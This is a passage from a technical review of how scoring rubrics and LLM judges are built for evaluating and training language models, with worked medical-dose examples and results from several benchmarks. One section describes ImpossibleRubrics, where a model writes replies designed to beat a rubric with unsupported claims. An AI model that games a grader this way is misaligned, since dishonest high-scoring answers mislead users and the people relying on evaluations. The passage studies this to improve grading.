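| Weak prerequisite | 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| Strong prerequisite | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Activation | 0 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Lv and colleagues trained two small models with rewards based on the same rubrics and compared four ways of handling the links. The figures are average scores on a medical, a writing and a legal benchmark.

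| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| No later credit if the earlier criterion fails | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Condition written into the later criterion, then an ordinary sum | 69.9 | 70.4 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

The all-or-nothing rule did worse than ignoring the links, probably because judges make mistakes. Under that rule, if a judge wrongly rejects a correct dose, the reply also loses its points for the measuring instructions. GEAR reduces those points, and removes them only if the link is an activation link.

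When the later criterion passed and the earlier one failed, the ordinary sum counted unsupported points or penalties worth an average of 9.2% of the rubric's positive weight. GEAR reduced this to 0.3%. Most of these cases presumably involved activation links, because a single strong prerequisite always leaves at least 20% of the credit, even if it fails.

GEAR also removes credit that a response deserves. When both criteria passed, GEAR kept an average of only 27% of the later credit, compared with 19% under the all-or-nothing rule. On human-labelled cases, the figures were 65% and 23%, so the size of the loss is uncertain. Annotators judged 91.7% of a sample of 180 links to be valid, but this check couldn't measure how many links were missing.

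Rubric authors can write the condition into the later criterion without new software, and doing so produced a little over half of GEAR's average gain. For example, the measuring criterion could become "explains how to measure a dose of 10 mg/kg with an oral syringe". The criterion is then less atomic, which is an advantage here.

### Does finer splitting improve grading?

Shen and colleagues make the strongest case for narrower criteria. They have a language model propose criteria, given the question and eight sample responses. If more than two of the samples meet a criterion, the model breaks it into narrower ones. Filters remove near-duplicates and any criterion that favours responses from a weaker model over those from a stronger one. The process stops after 15 rejected proposals, and the average rubric grows from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

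One study tested GPT-4o as a judge on 350 pairs from JudgeBench, a set of difficult response pairs in which the judge has to pick the better response.

| Rubric | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6% |
| Written from the question alone | 42.9% |
| Written from the question and sample responses | 66.8% |
| Split and filtered, equal weights | 70.0% |
| Split and filtered, weights adjusted for correlation | 73.3% |

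Of the paper's headline gain of 17.7 points, 11.2 came from showing the rubric writer some responses, 3.2 from splitting and filtering together, and 3.3 from the weights. The gain from splitting was also sensitive to when the process stopped. When it stopped after 5, 10 or 20 rejections instead of 15, accuracy with equal weights was between 66.3% and 68.6%, hardly different from the unsplit rubric. With adjusted weights, accuracy never fell below 71.4%. On a larger set of human preferences, splitting and filtering added 6.5 points with GPT-4o and 2.3 with Llama 3.1 405B.

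Shen and colleagues look for new and more demanding requirements within a broad criterion, whereas the Washington example separates two facts that were already in the criterion. A benefit from their procedure doesn't prove that dividing a compound criterion is useful.

Tkachenko and colleagues prefer the smallest rubric that can tell good responses from bad, because every extra criterion adds cost and another chance for the judge to err. Their system adds missing criteria and then removes those that an evasive response could satisfy. A model trained on these rubrics scored 4.5% better on HealthBench than one trained on rubrics from Shen and colleagues' method. The two systems differ in many other ways, so this doesn't settle how many criteria are best.

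A separate question is whether the judge should mark each criterion in its own call, as *Autorubric* does. The number of calls grows quickly. Rao and Callison-Burch needed 5,586 verdicts to compare three research assistants. They rely on earlier research as evidence that separate calls help, and none of their main experiments isolates the effect.

One experiment shows a practical use for separate verdicts. Llama 3.1 8B reviewed ten scientific papers with a vague one-line instruction and scored 0.47 on a rubric of ten criteria. Another model then rewrote the instruction using the list of failed criteria, and the score rose to 0.85. With a different grader and new reviews, the score rose from 0.58 to 0.74. The experiment didn't test how well the second model would have done with only an overall score.

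The main evidence against finer grading comes from RAND, a US research organization. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) compared five grading methods against expert scores. In the simplest, the judge applied the full rubric in one call. In criteria decomposition, a language model first divided a broad scale into criteria and subcriteria, and software chose their weights using 85 synthetic examples. The list-of-items method used one call for each requirement in an existing list. In the other two methods, software rewrote the rubric or optimized the prompt.

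The table shows the average error on school essays, harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, and biology questions. Errors are normalized so that different scales are comparable.

| Judge | Essays, full rubric | Essays, decomposed | HarmBench, full rubric | HarmBench, decomposed | Biology, one call | Biology, one call per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.134 | 0.136 | 0.098 | 0.235 | 0.120 | 0.144 |
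| GPT-4o | 0.119 | 0.155 | 0.105 | 0.196 | 0.131 | 0.146 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.128 | 0.142 | 0.114 | 0.218 | 0.152 | 0.136 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.129 | 0.167 | 0.146 | 0.251 | 0.175 | 0.148 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.136 | 0.180 | 0.133 | 0.387 | 0.263 | 0.155 |

Splitting requirements increased the error in all ten comparisons, though only negligibly for GPT-4.1 on essays. On HarmBench, the error rose by at least 70% for every judge. The experts there made a single yes-or-no decision about whether a response carried out the harmful request, and the benchmark's score was the sum of three such decisions. The nine graded subcriteria that this decision was split into probably measured something else.

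Dev and colleagues suspect that the method also fitted its synthetic examples too closely. With GPT-4.1 mini as judge, the structure they used for essays had an error of 0.090 on the synthetic essays and 0.142 on the real ones. Adding criteria or subcriteria brought no steady benefit in the synthetic tests either.

These results are a good reason not to let a model split a general impression into parts it invents, but they don't show that an author should combine separate facts into one requirement. The biology rubrics already consisted of separate requirements, between 1 and 22 per question, and the experiment changed only whether the judge marked them together or one at a time.

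Marking them one at a time helped the three smaller judges and slightly hurt the two larger ones, but with only 48 questions, most of these differences could be due to chance. On a fourth benchmark, about ordering DNA through a supplier's software, separate marking increased the error for all five judges. Dev and colleagues recommend using a single call by default and testing separate calls when the judge is small or the list is long. All five judges were models from 2024 and 2025, so a newer small model may handle a full list better.

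## When should a criterion describe a known error?

Suppose a reply recommends 10 mg/kg every 8 hours and says to check the child's kidney function, but adds that the parent can give 100 mg/kg if the fever hasn't gone by evening. It still meets the criteria "recommends 10 mg/kg every 8 hours" and "says to check kidney function", because a positive criterion only tests whether something is in the reply. The simplest way to lower the score is to add a negative criterion, which describes a fault and has a negative weight. An author can't write one for every possible error, so the best candidates are errors that actually occur in answers to the question and could hurt someone who acted on them.

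### Naming the error

The criterion "contains inaccuracies" only catches errors the judge can recognize, so a judge that takes 100 mg/kg for a normal dose will find nothing wrong. "States the correct dose" has the same problem. The judge needs no medical knowledge to apply "recommends 100 mg/kg", but the author has to know which errors to look for as well as the right answer. A pharmacist who has seen people confuse 10 with 100, or milligrams with millilitres, knows this, while someone who copied the dose from a reference book probably doesn't.

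A criterion that names only one wrong dose is narrow, since it doesn't cover a reply that recommends 90 mg/kg. If 15 mg/kg is the most a child can safely take, "recommends more than 15 mg/kg per dose" covers both errors. The author could also change the positive criterion to "recommends 10 mg/kg and no other dose". A reply that recommends any second dose would fail that criterion, but a reply that gives no dose would get the same score on it as one that gives a dangerous dose.

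The criterion's verb matters too, because "Mentions 100 mg/kg" would penalize a reply that warns the parent never to give that much. The difference between mentioning a topic and asserting something about it therefore applies to errors as well as to correct answers.

### Errors taken from real answers

*Beyond Fluency* uses negative criteria to penalize errors found in models' answers. Native speakers wrote the benchmark's 31 questions about Saudi dialect and culture, including one about a phrase that literally tells someone to "blue the grocery" but means "dash to the shop and come back". For each question, experts wrote the correct answer and the positive criteria before seeing any model's output. They then marked the answers of four models and added a negative criterion for each error that an answer introduced. The negative criteria therefore differed between models, while the positive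 criteria were the same for all four.

Penalties can push a score below zero. The experts intended this because a confident wrong explanation misleads the reader more than no explanation does. Each of the four models scored below zero on at least one question. GPT-5.6 had both the highest score on any question (88.9%) and the lowest (−44.8%).

The experts also sorted 466 errors by type: 11.2% were fabrications and 37.3% were what the benchmark calls "ambiguous framing", such as the wrong level of formality or an explanation that distorts a phrase's significance without being false. These figures include missed positive criteria, so they don't show the mix for negative criteria alone, and the framing category depends heavily on the expert's judgement. Still, a criterion that covers only false statements would probably miss many of the faults a Saudi reader would notice.

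Writing separate penalties for each model makes comparisons less fair. A model can lose more points because its answers contain more errors, or because an expert happened to read them more closely. An expert would also have to read every answer from a fifth model, and training produces far too many answers for that. One solution is to pool the errors in a shared rubric. If one model explains the phrase about the shop as a remark about colour, the author can add that misreading to the rubric and check every model's answer for it.

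A language model can also produce errors on request. Tkachenko and colleagues had a model write bad answers with flaws the current rubric might miss, then turned the defects a second model found into new criteria. This raised the average rank correlation with experts' rubrics from 0.362 to 0.388, more than any other step in the first round of their procedure. But a model asked to write a bad answer may not make the mistakes models make by accident, so real answers seem a better source of errors when an author has them.

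### Two ways to count a fault

Suppose the rubric gives +5 for the right dose, +3 for the kidney check and −6 for recommending 100 mg/kg. According to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), HealthBench adds the weights of all the criteria the judge marks as met, including negative ones, and divides by the total positive weight, which is 8 here. Another rule gives a reply 6 points for avoiding the overdose and divides by 14.

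| What the reply contains | HealthBench's rule | Rule that credits avoided faults |
|---|---|---|
| Right dose, kidney check | 8/8 = 1.00 | 14/14 = 1.00 |
| Right dose, kidney check, overdose | 2/8 = 0.25 | 8/14 = 0.57 |
| Nothing | 0/8 = 0 | 6/14 = 0.43 |
| Kidney check, overdose | −3/8 = −0.38 | 3/14 = 0.21 |
| Overdose | −6/8 = −0.75 | 0/14 = 0 |

An empty reply scoring 0.43 looks absurd, but both rules put the five replies in the same order. This is true of any rubric. If P is the total positive weight and Q is the total size of the penalties, then

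score with avoided faults credited = (P × HealthBench score + Q) / (P + Q)

For a given question, P and Q are the same for every reply, so the second rule only shifts and compresses the scores. The choice of rule matters when a benchmark averages over questions. A model that never answered would average 0 under HealthBench's rule, but under the second rule its average would depend on how many penalties the rubrics contain.

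Training algorithms usually compare replies to the same question. If the algorithm also rescales the differences by their spread, both rules give it the same signal, unless the developer replaces negative scores with 0, as the ordinary reward in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* does. The last three replies in the table would then all get 0 under HealthBench's rule, and a model whose reply contained only the overdose would gain nothing by leaving it out. The second rule avoids this problem because it never produces negative scores.

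The size of the penalty also affects whether a model should guess. Suppose a model gives the right dose with probability p and otherwise recommends the overdose. Answering then earns 5p − 6(1 − p) points on average, which is better than silence only if p is above 6/11, or about 55%. With a 20-point penalty, p would have to be above 80%. Without a penalty, any guess is worth making. A heavy penalty is reasonable for a dangerous drug, but on a harmless question it would teach the model to avoid answering.

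### Does a reply that says nothing pass?

Tkachenko and colleagues use only positive weights, so their criteria about faults take the form "does not…", and a reply earns points by avoiding the fault. Their system removes criteria that an evasive reply could satisfy. In one HealthBench question, the user's friend has eaten peanuts, has a badly swollen throat and is struggling to breathe. The system labelled a criterion against reassuring the user that they could manage this at home "shallow" and removed it, because a reply can meet it without offering any help.

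This objection is valid for the score itself, since an empty reply gets 0.43. It doesn't apply to HealthBench's rule, which gives an empty reply no points. It is also weaker when rubrics are used to rank replies, which is how Tkachenko and colleagues test theirs. A criterion that every reply meets adds the same points to each and can't change their order. If some replies commit the fault, removing the criterion loses useful information.

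Their peanut example seems to contradict this, but at least one of its criteria has a different fault from being easy to meet, because it penalizes something a good reply may do. Adding four criteria, three of them worded "does not…", lowered the rank correlation with the physicians' rubric from 0.613 to 0.420, and removing a number of such criteria then raised it to 0.925. The order could only have changed if the replies received different verdicts on some of these criteria. One of the additions forbids stating with certainty that the condition is anaphylaxis, a life-threatening allergic reaction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 told the user that it was, while Gemini 2.5 Flash said that it could be, and Claude's reply scored higher on the physicians' rubric.

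A positive statement can often replace a prohibition. The same rubric also requires the reply to state that over-the-counter medicines alone aren't sufficient. An empty reply fails this criterion, and so does one that recommends only an antihistamine. The prohibition is then needed only for replies that contradict themselves, such as one that gives the warning and later suggests waiting to see if an antihistamine works.

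### What "met" means for a fault

When a criterion has a negative weight, the judge has to answer "met" if the reply contains the fault. A judge can easily get this backwards because "met" sounds like praise. If it reverses its answers on the overdose criterion, the reply with the overdose gets 1.00 and the one without it gets 0.25.

In *LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 649 Chinese legal questions, experts give each criterion between −10 and 10 points. Criteria with negative points describe incorrect, unsafe or misleading content, and the benchmark uses HealthBench's scoring rule. The judge only decides whether a reply satisfies each criterion, and software adds up the points. The paper sometimes uses "triggers" instead of "satisfies". That seems a better word for faults, since it is odd to say that a reply satisfies "cites a law that no longer applies".

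Developers can also explain the convention to the judge. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the judge's instructions state that criteria with negative weights describe undesirable behaviour, and tell it to "return true when that behavior is present". Each criterion is also labelled positive or negative.

The author can make the mistake as well, by combining a negative weight with wording that already contains a "not".

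| Criterion | Weight | Points if the reply recommends 100 mg/kg | Points if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends 100 mg/kg | −6 | −6 | 0 |
| Does not recommend 100 mg/kg | +6 | 0 | +6 |
| Does not recommend 100 mg/kg | −6 | 0 | −6 |

The last version penalizes safe replies, as did Dhole and Agichtein's example of a deduction for avoiding home treatment. The middle version follows the rule in *Chasing the Tail* that "yes" should always mean a good answer, and it separates the two replies by 6 points, as the first version does. It may suit a judge that keeps misapplying the convention, although a judge can also misread a "not".

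Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether a judge's verdict flips when a criterion's meaning is reversed. They took 1,000 HealthBench conversations with replies from two models and used Mistral-7B to reverse a criterion, leaving the conversation and reply unchanged. The verdict should have flipped, but it did so for only 16.8% of the replies from Gemma 7B and 32.2% of those from Llama 3.1 8B.

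Those names refer to the models that wrote the replies. The judge in the study was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about the judges that developers use now. It also had trouble with unaltered criteria. In another test, Mistral-7B wrote one reply to meet a criterion and one to violate it, and the judge gave the expected opposite verdicts in only 37.7% of 493 cases.

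Some of the verdicts that didn't flip may have been right. If "recommends seeing a doctor" becomes "advises against seeing a doctor", a reply that never mentions doctors meets neither criterion, so the judge should answer "not met" both times. The test also doesn't directly measure how often judges misread a penalty, because its criteria had no negative weights. Han and Kim's single example is more relevant, because two much newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna, gave the wrong verdict on a criterion that described a fault. Before using negative criteria, an author can test the judge on two short replies, one with the fault and one without.

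### Deducting twice for one mistake

If a rubric gives 5 points for the correct dose of 10 mg/kg and subtracts 6 for recommending 100 mg/kg, the correct dose scores 5, no dose scores 0, and the overdose scores −6. Without the negative criterion, a dangerous overdose would score the same as no dose, so the criterion is needed even though it may seem to punish one mistake twice.

If every reply must either meet the positive criterion or make the error, a negative criterion only adds weight. Suppose a user wants at most 100 words, and the rubric gives +3 for staying within the limit and −3 for exceeding it. Every reply does one or the other, so a single criterion worth 6 points would separate the replies just as well.

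A real double penalty occurs when two negative criteria describe the same error. If the author adds "recommends a dose that could poison the child" at −6, the score of a reply with the kidney check and the overdose falls from −3/8 to −9/8. The same happens if an author penalizes a wrong dose per kilogram and also the wrong daily total and number of tablets that follow from it. Chen and colleagues therefore forbid a rubric from assessing the same legal point more than once. The author could penalize only the wrong dose per kilogram, or only the wrong number of tablets if the parent will act on that number.

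### Writing failure conditions into the criteria

Another weakness of an ordinary deduction is that a reply can earn the points back elsewhere. If the rubric offers 6 more points for advice about rest, fluids and follow-up, a reply can recommend the overdose and make up the lost points with routine advice. To prevent this, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* changes how the criteria combine.

A language model sorts a question's criteria into two to five groups and rewrites each group as one description. The description ends with a failure clause, a condition that makes the whole group count as unmet, such as delaying urgent care. For the child's medicine, the description could require the right dose and a kidney check, with a clause that fails any reply that also recommends a higher dose. The contradictory reply would then get 0/8 for this group instead of 2/8, whatever other advice it gave.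 An empty reply would also get 0, because it avoids the fault but doesn't meet the positive requirements.

In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B was trained on medical questions three times with each of several versions of the reward. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then scored the answers on two measures. "Coverage" is the score on HealthBench's criteria for each question. "Appropriateness" is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether a reply states an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it in text.

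| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Separate criteria, weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Rewritten groups, explicit failure sentences removed | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Most of the improvement over the weighted sum came from grouping. Removing the failure clauses lowered appropriateness by 2.3 points, which is less than the ±2.7 variation between training runs of the full method. The clauses may matter more than this suggests, because the test deleted only sentences that matched certain explicit phrases and left other failure conditions in the text. Even with the clauses, the trained model scored well below the untrained one on appropriateness.

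A separate experiment, done before training, gives clearer evidence that the failure clauses affect the reward. The researchers inserted a recommendation for a needless high-risk medical test into the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. With separate criteria, the reward rose by 0.3 points, because no criterion forbade the test. With grouped criteria, it fell by 1.4 points in the original wording and by 5.8 when the failure clauses were added. Merely rephrasing an answer changed the reward by about one point, so only the 5.8-point drop is clearly larger than the effect of rephrasing. Naming a failure condition can therefore lower the reward for an answer with that fault, but this doesn't establish that a model trained for hundreds of steps will give better advice.

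### Errors that nobody listed

In one of their prompts for *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) write that "the ways an answer can go wrong cannot be enumerated", unlike the content an answer needs. They therefore check every sentence of an answer, so nobody has to predict the errors.

A model first splits the answer into units of about one sentence. A grader then decides whether each unit is factually correct and whether the answer needs it. To judge need, it matches each criterion that the answer meets to the sentences responsible, and those sentences share one point of credit. If three sentences repeat the dose, each gets a third of a point. Sentences below a threshold, which the grader sets for each answer, count as unnecessary. Precision is the share of sentences that are both correct and necessary, and recall is the ordinary rubric score. The reward combines them:

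reward = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the earlier example, a short answer makes ten claims, four of which match the rubric, and a long answer makes 30, seven of which match. The ordinary rubric gives them 0.4 and 0.7. If only the matching claims count as correct and necessary, precision is 0.4 for the short answer and 0.23 for the long one. The rewards are then 0.40 and 0.35, so the short answer scores higher.

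Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions and compared this reward with several others. GPT-5.4 measured recall and precision. Without seeing a rubric, it also compared each trained model's answers with the untrained model's. The last column gives answer length as a multiple of the untrained model's.

| Training reward | Recall | Precision | Preferred to untrained model | Length |
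|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric score | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 3.8 |
| Rubric score with two general criteria added | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 3.5 |
| Rubric score with heavier weights on existing prohibitions | 36.4% | 24.2% | 8.5% | 3.7 |
| Sentence check, prohibitions written for each new answer | 36.8% | 39.3% | 14.3% | 2.8 |
| Sentence check, prohibitions written before training | 38.0% | 35.1% | 20.7% | 2.8 |
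| Sentence check, two general questions | 33.8% | 47.7% | 44.0% | 1.8 |
| Full method | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 1.5 |

The two general criteria in the second row, which require every part of the answer to be necessary and every claim to be correct, hardly helped. They are close to "contains inaccuracies" written as a positive requirement. They worked far better when the grader applied them to each sentence. When a long answer gets a single verdict, the model gains little by removing one bad claim while others remain, whereas a check on each sentence rewards every correction. Increasing the weights of existing prohibitions didn't solve the problem either, perhaps because prohibitions make up so little of these rubrics.

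A model wrote the prohibitions in the fourth row after reading each answer with labels showing which sentences had earned credit. It looked for faults in the uncredited sentences and wrote rules against them, such as "Do not repeat an earlier sentence." A grader then applied the rules to every sentence without seeing the labels. The rules are mostly about padding, repetition and digression, so we can't infer from the result how well a criterion like "recommends 100 mg/kg" would work in training.

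The rules written for each new answer did worse than a fixed list for each question. One possible reason is that two answers to the same question were then judged against different prohibitions, which made their scores harder to compare, as with the separate penalties for each model in the Saudi benchmark. But the exact preference rates are unreliable. When Ryu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 different instructions for comparing answers, the fixed list's rate rose from 20.7% to 88.6%, ahead of the full method's 84.8%. The rules written for each answer again came last of these four, at 65.2%.

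Checking every sentence catches errors that the rubric's author didn't foresee, but it gives them all the same weight. Suppose a ten-sentence reply meets every positive criterion, and its only fault is one sentence that recommends an overdose of 100 mg/kg. Its precision is 0.9 and its recall is 1, so the reward is 0.95. The reward would be the same if that sentence were a needless closing pleasantry. The grader must also recognize the overdose without a criterion that describes it. For an error that could kill someone, the rubric still needs a heavily weighted negative criterion.

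## What if the stated answer is too narrow or wrong?

A precise criterion catches wrong answers that a vague one would let through, but it can also reject right answers that its author didn't think of. If two antibiotics work equally well against an infection and the criterion names only one, a reply that recommends the other gets no credit. The stated answer can also be wrong. If the author types 100 mg/kg instead of 10 mg/kg, the criterion rewards a tenfold overdose and fails the right dose.

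A more capable judge doesn't solve this problem, because it would have to ignore a false criterion to reach the right verdict. Stating the answer therefore improves grading only when the author is right more often than the judge would be without help. That is likely for a pharmacist who has just checked the label, and less certain for a language model writing from memory.

A faulty criterion can do more damage in training than random grading errors, because it applies to every reply to the question and always skews the scores in the same direction. Suppose two of four replies recommend the antibiotic listed in the criterion and two recommend an unlisted one that is just as good. The scores are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so training makes the model recommend the listed drug more often. The model may eventually stop suggesting the unlisted drug, which is a problem for patients allergic to the listed one.

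### Repairs for five common cases

An author can often widen a criterion without making it vague. The criteria in this table are illustrations.

| Why a right reply fails | Criterion that is too narrow | Repaired criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Several answers are right | Names Anne L'Huillier as a winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Physics | Names any of the following as a winner: Pierre Agostini, Ferenc Krausz, Anne L'Huillier |
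| A range is acceptable | Recommends 84 mL/hour | Recommends between 80 and 90 mL/hour |
| The reply uses another unit | Recommends 0.4 mg of folic acid a day | Recommends 0.4 mg of folic acid a day or the same amount in another unit, such as 400 micrograms |
| The value depends on the patient | Recommends 0.4 mg of folic acid a day | Recommends 0.4 mg a day for women who are not in a high-risk group |
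| The guideline has changed | Gives the starting dose as 5 mg | Gives the starting dose as 5 mg, according to the label in force on 1 March 2026 |

"Any of the following" works when the author can list every right answer. It also needs a limit, such as "and names nobody who didn't win", because otherwise a reply that names twenty physicists, including one winner, would pass. Many medical questions have no complete list of right answers. For these, the author can describe what qualifies, as in "names an antibiotic that works against this bacterium, such as A or B", but the judge then has to determine whether a third drug qualifies. If the judge can return "cannot assess", a person can check the third drug and add it to the list if it qualifies.

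The width of a tolerance should depend on how the difference would affect the patient. In the earlier fluid question, the correct rates add up to 600 mL. Accepting 80 to 90 mL/hour for the last five hours, instead of exactly 84, would allow totals from 580 to 630 mL, within 5% of the target. A doctor would have to confirm that this is safe, and no tolerance should extend past a safety limit. The bicarbonate rubric's "about 150 mEq" gives no range, so each judge has to choose one.

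The author must also decide how to treat a reply that gives a range. "Between 50 and 500 mL/hour" includes the right rate but is too wide to be useful. The criterion can require the reply's whole range to fall within the accepted range.

### Matching doses on drug labels

The benchmark *FDARxBench* (Xiong, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) has detailed matching rules for 17,223 questions about 700 US drug labels, the official documents on how to use prescription medicines. GPT-5.1 judges each reply against a reference answer. If the reference gives a dose, frequency, duration or laboratory threshold, the reply must have the same key numbers. Changes of format don't matter, so "once daily 5 mg" matches "5 mg once daily". A different number is wrong if it would change the dosing or who is eligible for the drug. A vague reply such as "take as directed on the label" usually counts as no attempt.

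One of the judge's sample questions is about the dose of saxagliptin, a diabetes drug, for patients with reduced kidney function. The reference answer is 2.5 mg once daily for patients whose estimated filtration rate is below 45. A reply that gives this dose for these patients passes in any wording, but one that recommends 5 mg regardless of kidney function is wrong.

The rules don't mention converting units. One reference answer gives the strength of a dextroamphetamine solution as 5 mg/5 mL. A solution of 1 mg/mL has the same strength, but a judge that took "the same key numbers" literally could reject it. The opposite error is more dangerous, because a judge that compares only the digits might accept 400 mg of folic acid instead of 400 micrograms, which is a thousand times too much.

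The judge seems strict. Three annotators checked 19 replies to questions that a single section of a label could answer. The published figures imply that the majority accepted 12 replies and the judge accepted 8 of those 12. The judge accepted none that the majority rejected. The annotators were also divided in three of the four disagreements, so most of these replies were borderline.

Some correct replies may also be marked wrong because the references are too narrow. A language model wrote each reference from one or two short parts of a label, and Xiong and colleagues warn that a fuller, accurate reply could count as wrong. The rules reject any serious contraindication that is missing from the reference, "even if it sounds medically plausible", so a reply could lose its credit for including a true warning from another part of the same label.

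The benchmark's results are consistent with this concern. When ten models received the exact passages behind each reference, they all scored between 77.6% and 81.7% on these single-section questions. The small Llama 3.1 8B was only four points behind GPT-5.2. Such different models would probably have scored further apart if their own mistakes caused all the failures, so the references or the judge may have caused some of the failures.

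### Values that depend on the patient or the date

*MIRA* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models leave out medical information when a user writes in simpler language. It varied the wording of 60 low-risk health questions in English and Chinese, and based a checklist for each on medical guidelines. One question is about folic acid, a vitamin that helps prevent defects of a baby's brain and spine. Its checklist requires 0.4 mg a day from at least three months before conception through the first trimester, and 4–5 mg a day for high-risk groups.

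Without the condition, the criterion "recommends 0.4 mg a day" would fail a reply that correctly recommends 4 mg to a high-risk woman. Widening it to "between 0.4 and 5 mg" would be worse, because it would accept a dose ten times too low for high-risk women or ten times too high for others. If the question describes the woman, the author needs to include only the dose for her group. Otherwise, one criterion can require 0.4 mg for most women and another 4–5 mg for high-risk groups.

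The checklists seem to have worked well for grading. GPT-5.4-mini rated the completeness of 230 responses on a five-point scale. It gave the same rating as the human annotators for 82.6% of them and was never more than one point away.

Guidelines can also differ between countries. One *MIRA* question asks at what ages people can get the human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccine, and lists a US and a Chinese medical society as its sources. If their age limits differ, a fixed criterion must name the country as well as the date. The question should too, or a reply could fail for following another valid guideline.

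Drug labels change as well. Xiong and colleagues published their questions as a fixed snapshot and kept each label's identifiers, so that later versions can track revised or withdrawn labels. An author can do the same on a smaller scale by recording the source and its date next to each criterion, which makes the affected criteria easy to find when a guideline changes. If the old dose turned out to be harmful, the author can also add a negative criterion for it, since models trained on older text may keep recommending it.

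### A rubric that turned missing evidence into "0.0%"

Sometimes the right answer is that nobody can give the requested value. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) includes a question that demands one definitive probability that ivermectin, a drug against parasites, prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The reply may use only excerpts from a 2022 review. The excerpts report no trials on preventing infection and very uncertain evidence about hospital patients, so they don't support any figure.

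Claude Sonnet wrote a 100-point rubric for this question. One criterion gave 20 points for a preventive probability of 0.0%, on the grounds that no trials existed. Two others gave 30 points in total for stating a single percentage and not hedging. A reply that asserted 0.0% scored 100, while an honest reply that explained why no estimate was possible scored 36. Any judge can check for 0.0%, but a lack of evidence is not evidence that the drug never works.

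The benchmark has 169 such impossible tasks, each with a small packet of evidence and a certificate listing what an honest reply may and may not claim. To test a model, Qin and colleagues have it write a rubric from the question and evidence, without the certificate. Claude Opus 5 then reads the rubric and writes a reply designed to score as highly as possible, honest or not. Claude Haiku 4.5 grades this reply and a prepared honest one, and Opus 5 checks the designed reply against the certificate. The rubric fails if the designed reply violates the certificate and scores at least as high as the honest one.

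The main test used 150 of the tasks and eleven rubric writers. The hard set has 45 tasks on which at least two of three reference models had already written failing rubrics, so high failure rates are expected there. The table shows how often the rubrics failed for five of the eleven writers and two fixed comparisons.

| Source of the rubric | 150 tasks | 45 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 8% | 36% |
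| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 26% | 82% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 98% |
| One generic rubric that rewards decisive, well-cited replies | – | 64% |
| The certificate, rewritten as a rubric | – | 0% |

On the hard set, the rubrics from seven of the eleven models failed at least as often as the generic one. Qin and colleagues suggest that the attacking model can learn from a specific criterion, such as "state the threshold", exactly which unsupported claim to make. This is a serious point against specific criteria, but the rubrics made from the certificates were also specific to each task and none of them failed, so what matters is whether the specific content is true. Their 0% failure rate is partly circular, though, because the same certificate was used to make the rubric and to determine which replies were dishonest.

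The exact rates are also uncertain because they depend on which model checks for violations. Qin and colleagues kept 45 rubrics, replies and scores fixed and changed only the checker. The failure rate was 33.3% with Claude Opus 5, 66.7% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 75.6% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The study doesn't establish which checker was most accurate.

A reply designed to beat the rubric is also a worst case. In a smaller test on 18 hard tasks, Claude Sonnet wrote five replies to each question without seeing the rubric, and a rubric written by Claude Opus was used to pick the best. In the 13 tasks with at least one honest reply, the chosen reply was never dishonest. Qin and colleagues didn't test training. It probably falls between the two tests, because the model never sees the rubric but has hundreds of steps to learn what the rubric rewards.

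Adding a sentence telling the rubric writer to reward faithful use of evidence reduced the failure rate on the hard set from 36% to 22% for Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 67% to 49% for Sonnet 5. An author can go further and state the right conclusion. For the ivermectin question, a positive criterion could require the reply to say that the evidence supports no estimate, and a negative one could deduct points for giving a percentage.

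People make this mistake too. One of the benchmark's own certificates, on vitamin D, at first accepted the reply "No, it does not reduce mortality", although there wasn't enough evidence to answer yes or no. Qin and colleagues found the error during calibration and corrected it. Questions with too little evidence need particular care. On the main set, three Claude models wrote failing rubrics for 52% to 60% of these questions, but for none of the questions built on a false premise.

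### Can a model find the faults by reading the rubric?

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* divides rubric failures into nine kinds, based on experts' critiques of 85 rubrics. The table applies them to a question about a child's medicine, where the right answer is 10 mg/kg every 8 hours.

| Kind of failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Subjective language | "Explains the dose clearly" |
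| Ungrounded verification | "States the correct dose" |
| Non-atomic | "Gives the dose and warns about allergies" |
| Missing criteria | Nothing in the rubric covers the interval |
| Rigid | "Gives the dose in a table", though the user didn't ask for one |
| Redundant criteria | "Recommends 10 mg/kg" and "Gives a dose of 10 mg per kilogram" |
| Hackable | "Lists at least ten safety tips" |
| Misaligned | "Recommends the standard adult dose" |
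| Miscalibrated weighting | One point for the dose and five for headings |

A criterion that states a false value probably fits best under "misaligned", which includes criteria based on incorrect assumptions, though it has no category of its own. An over-narrow criterion is usually "rigid".

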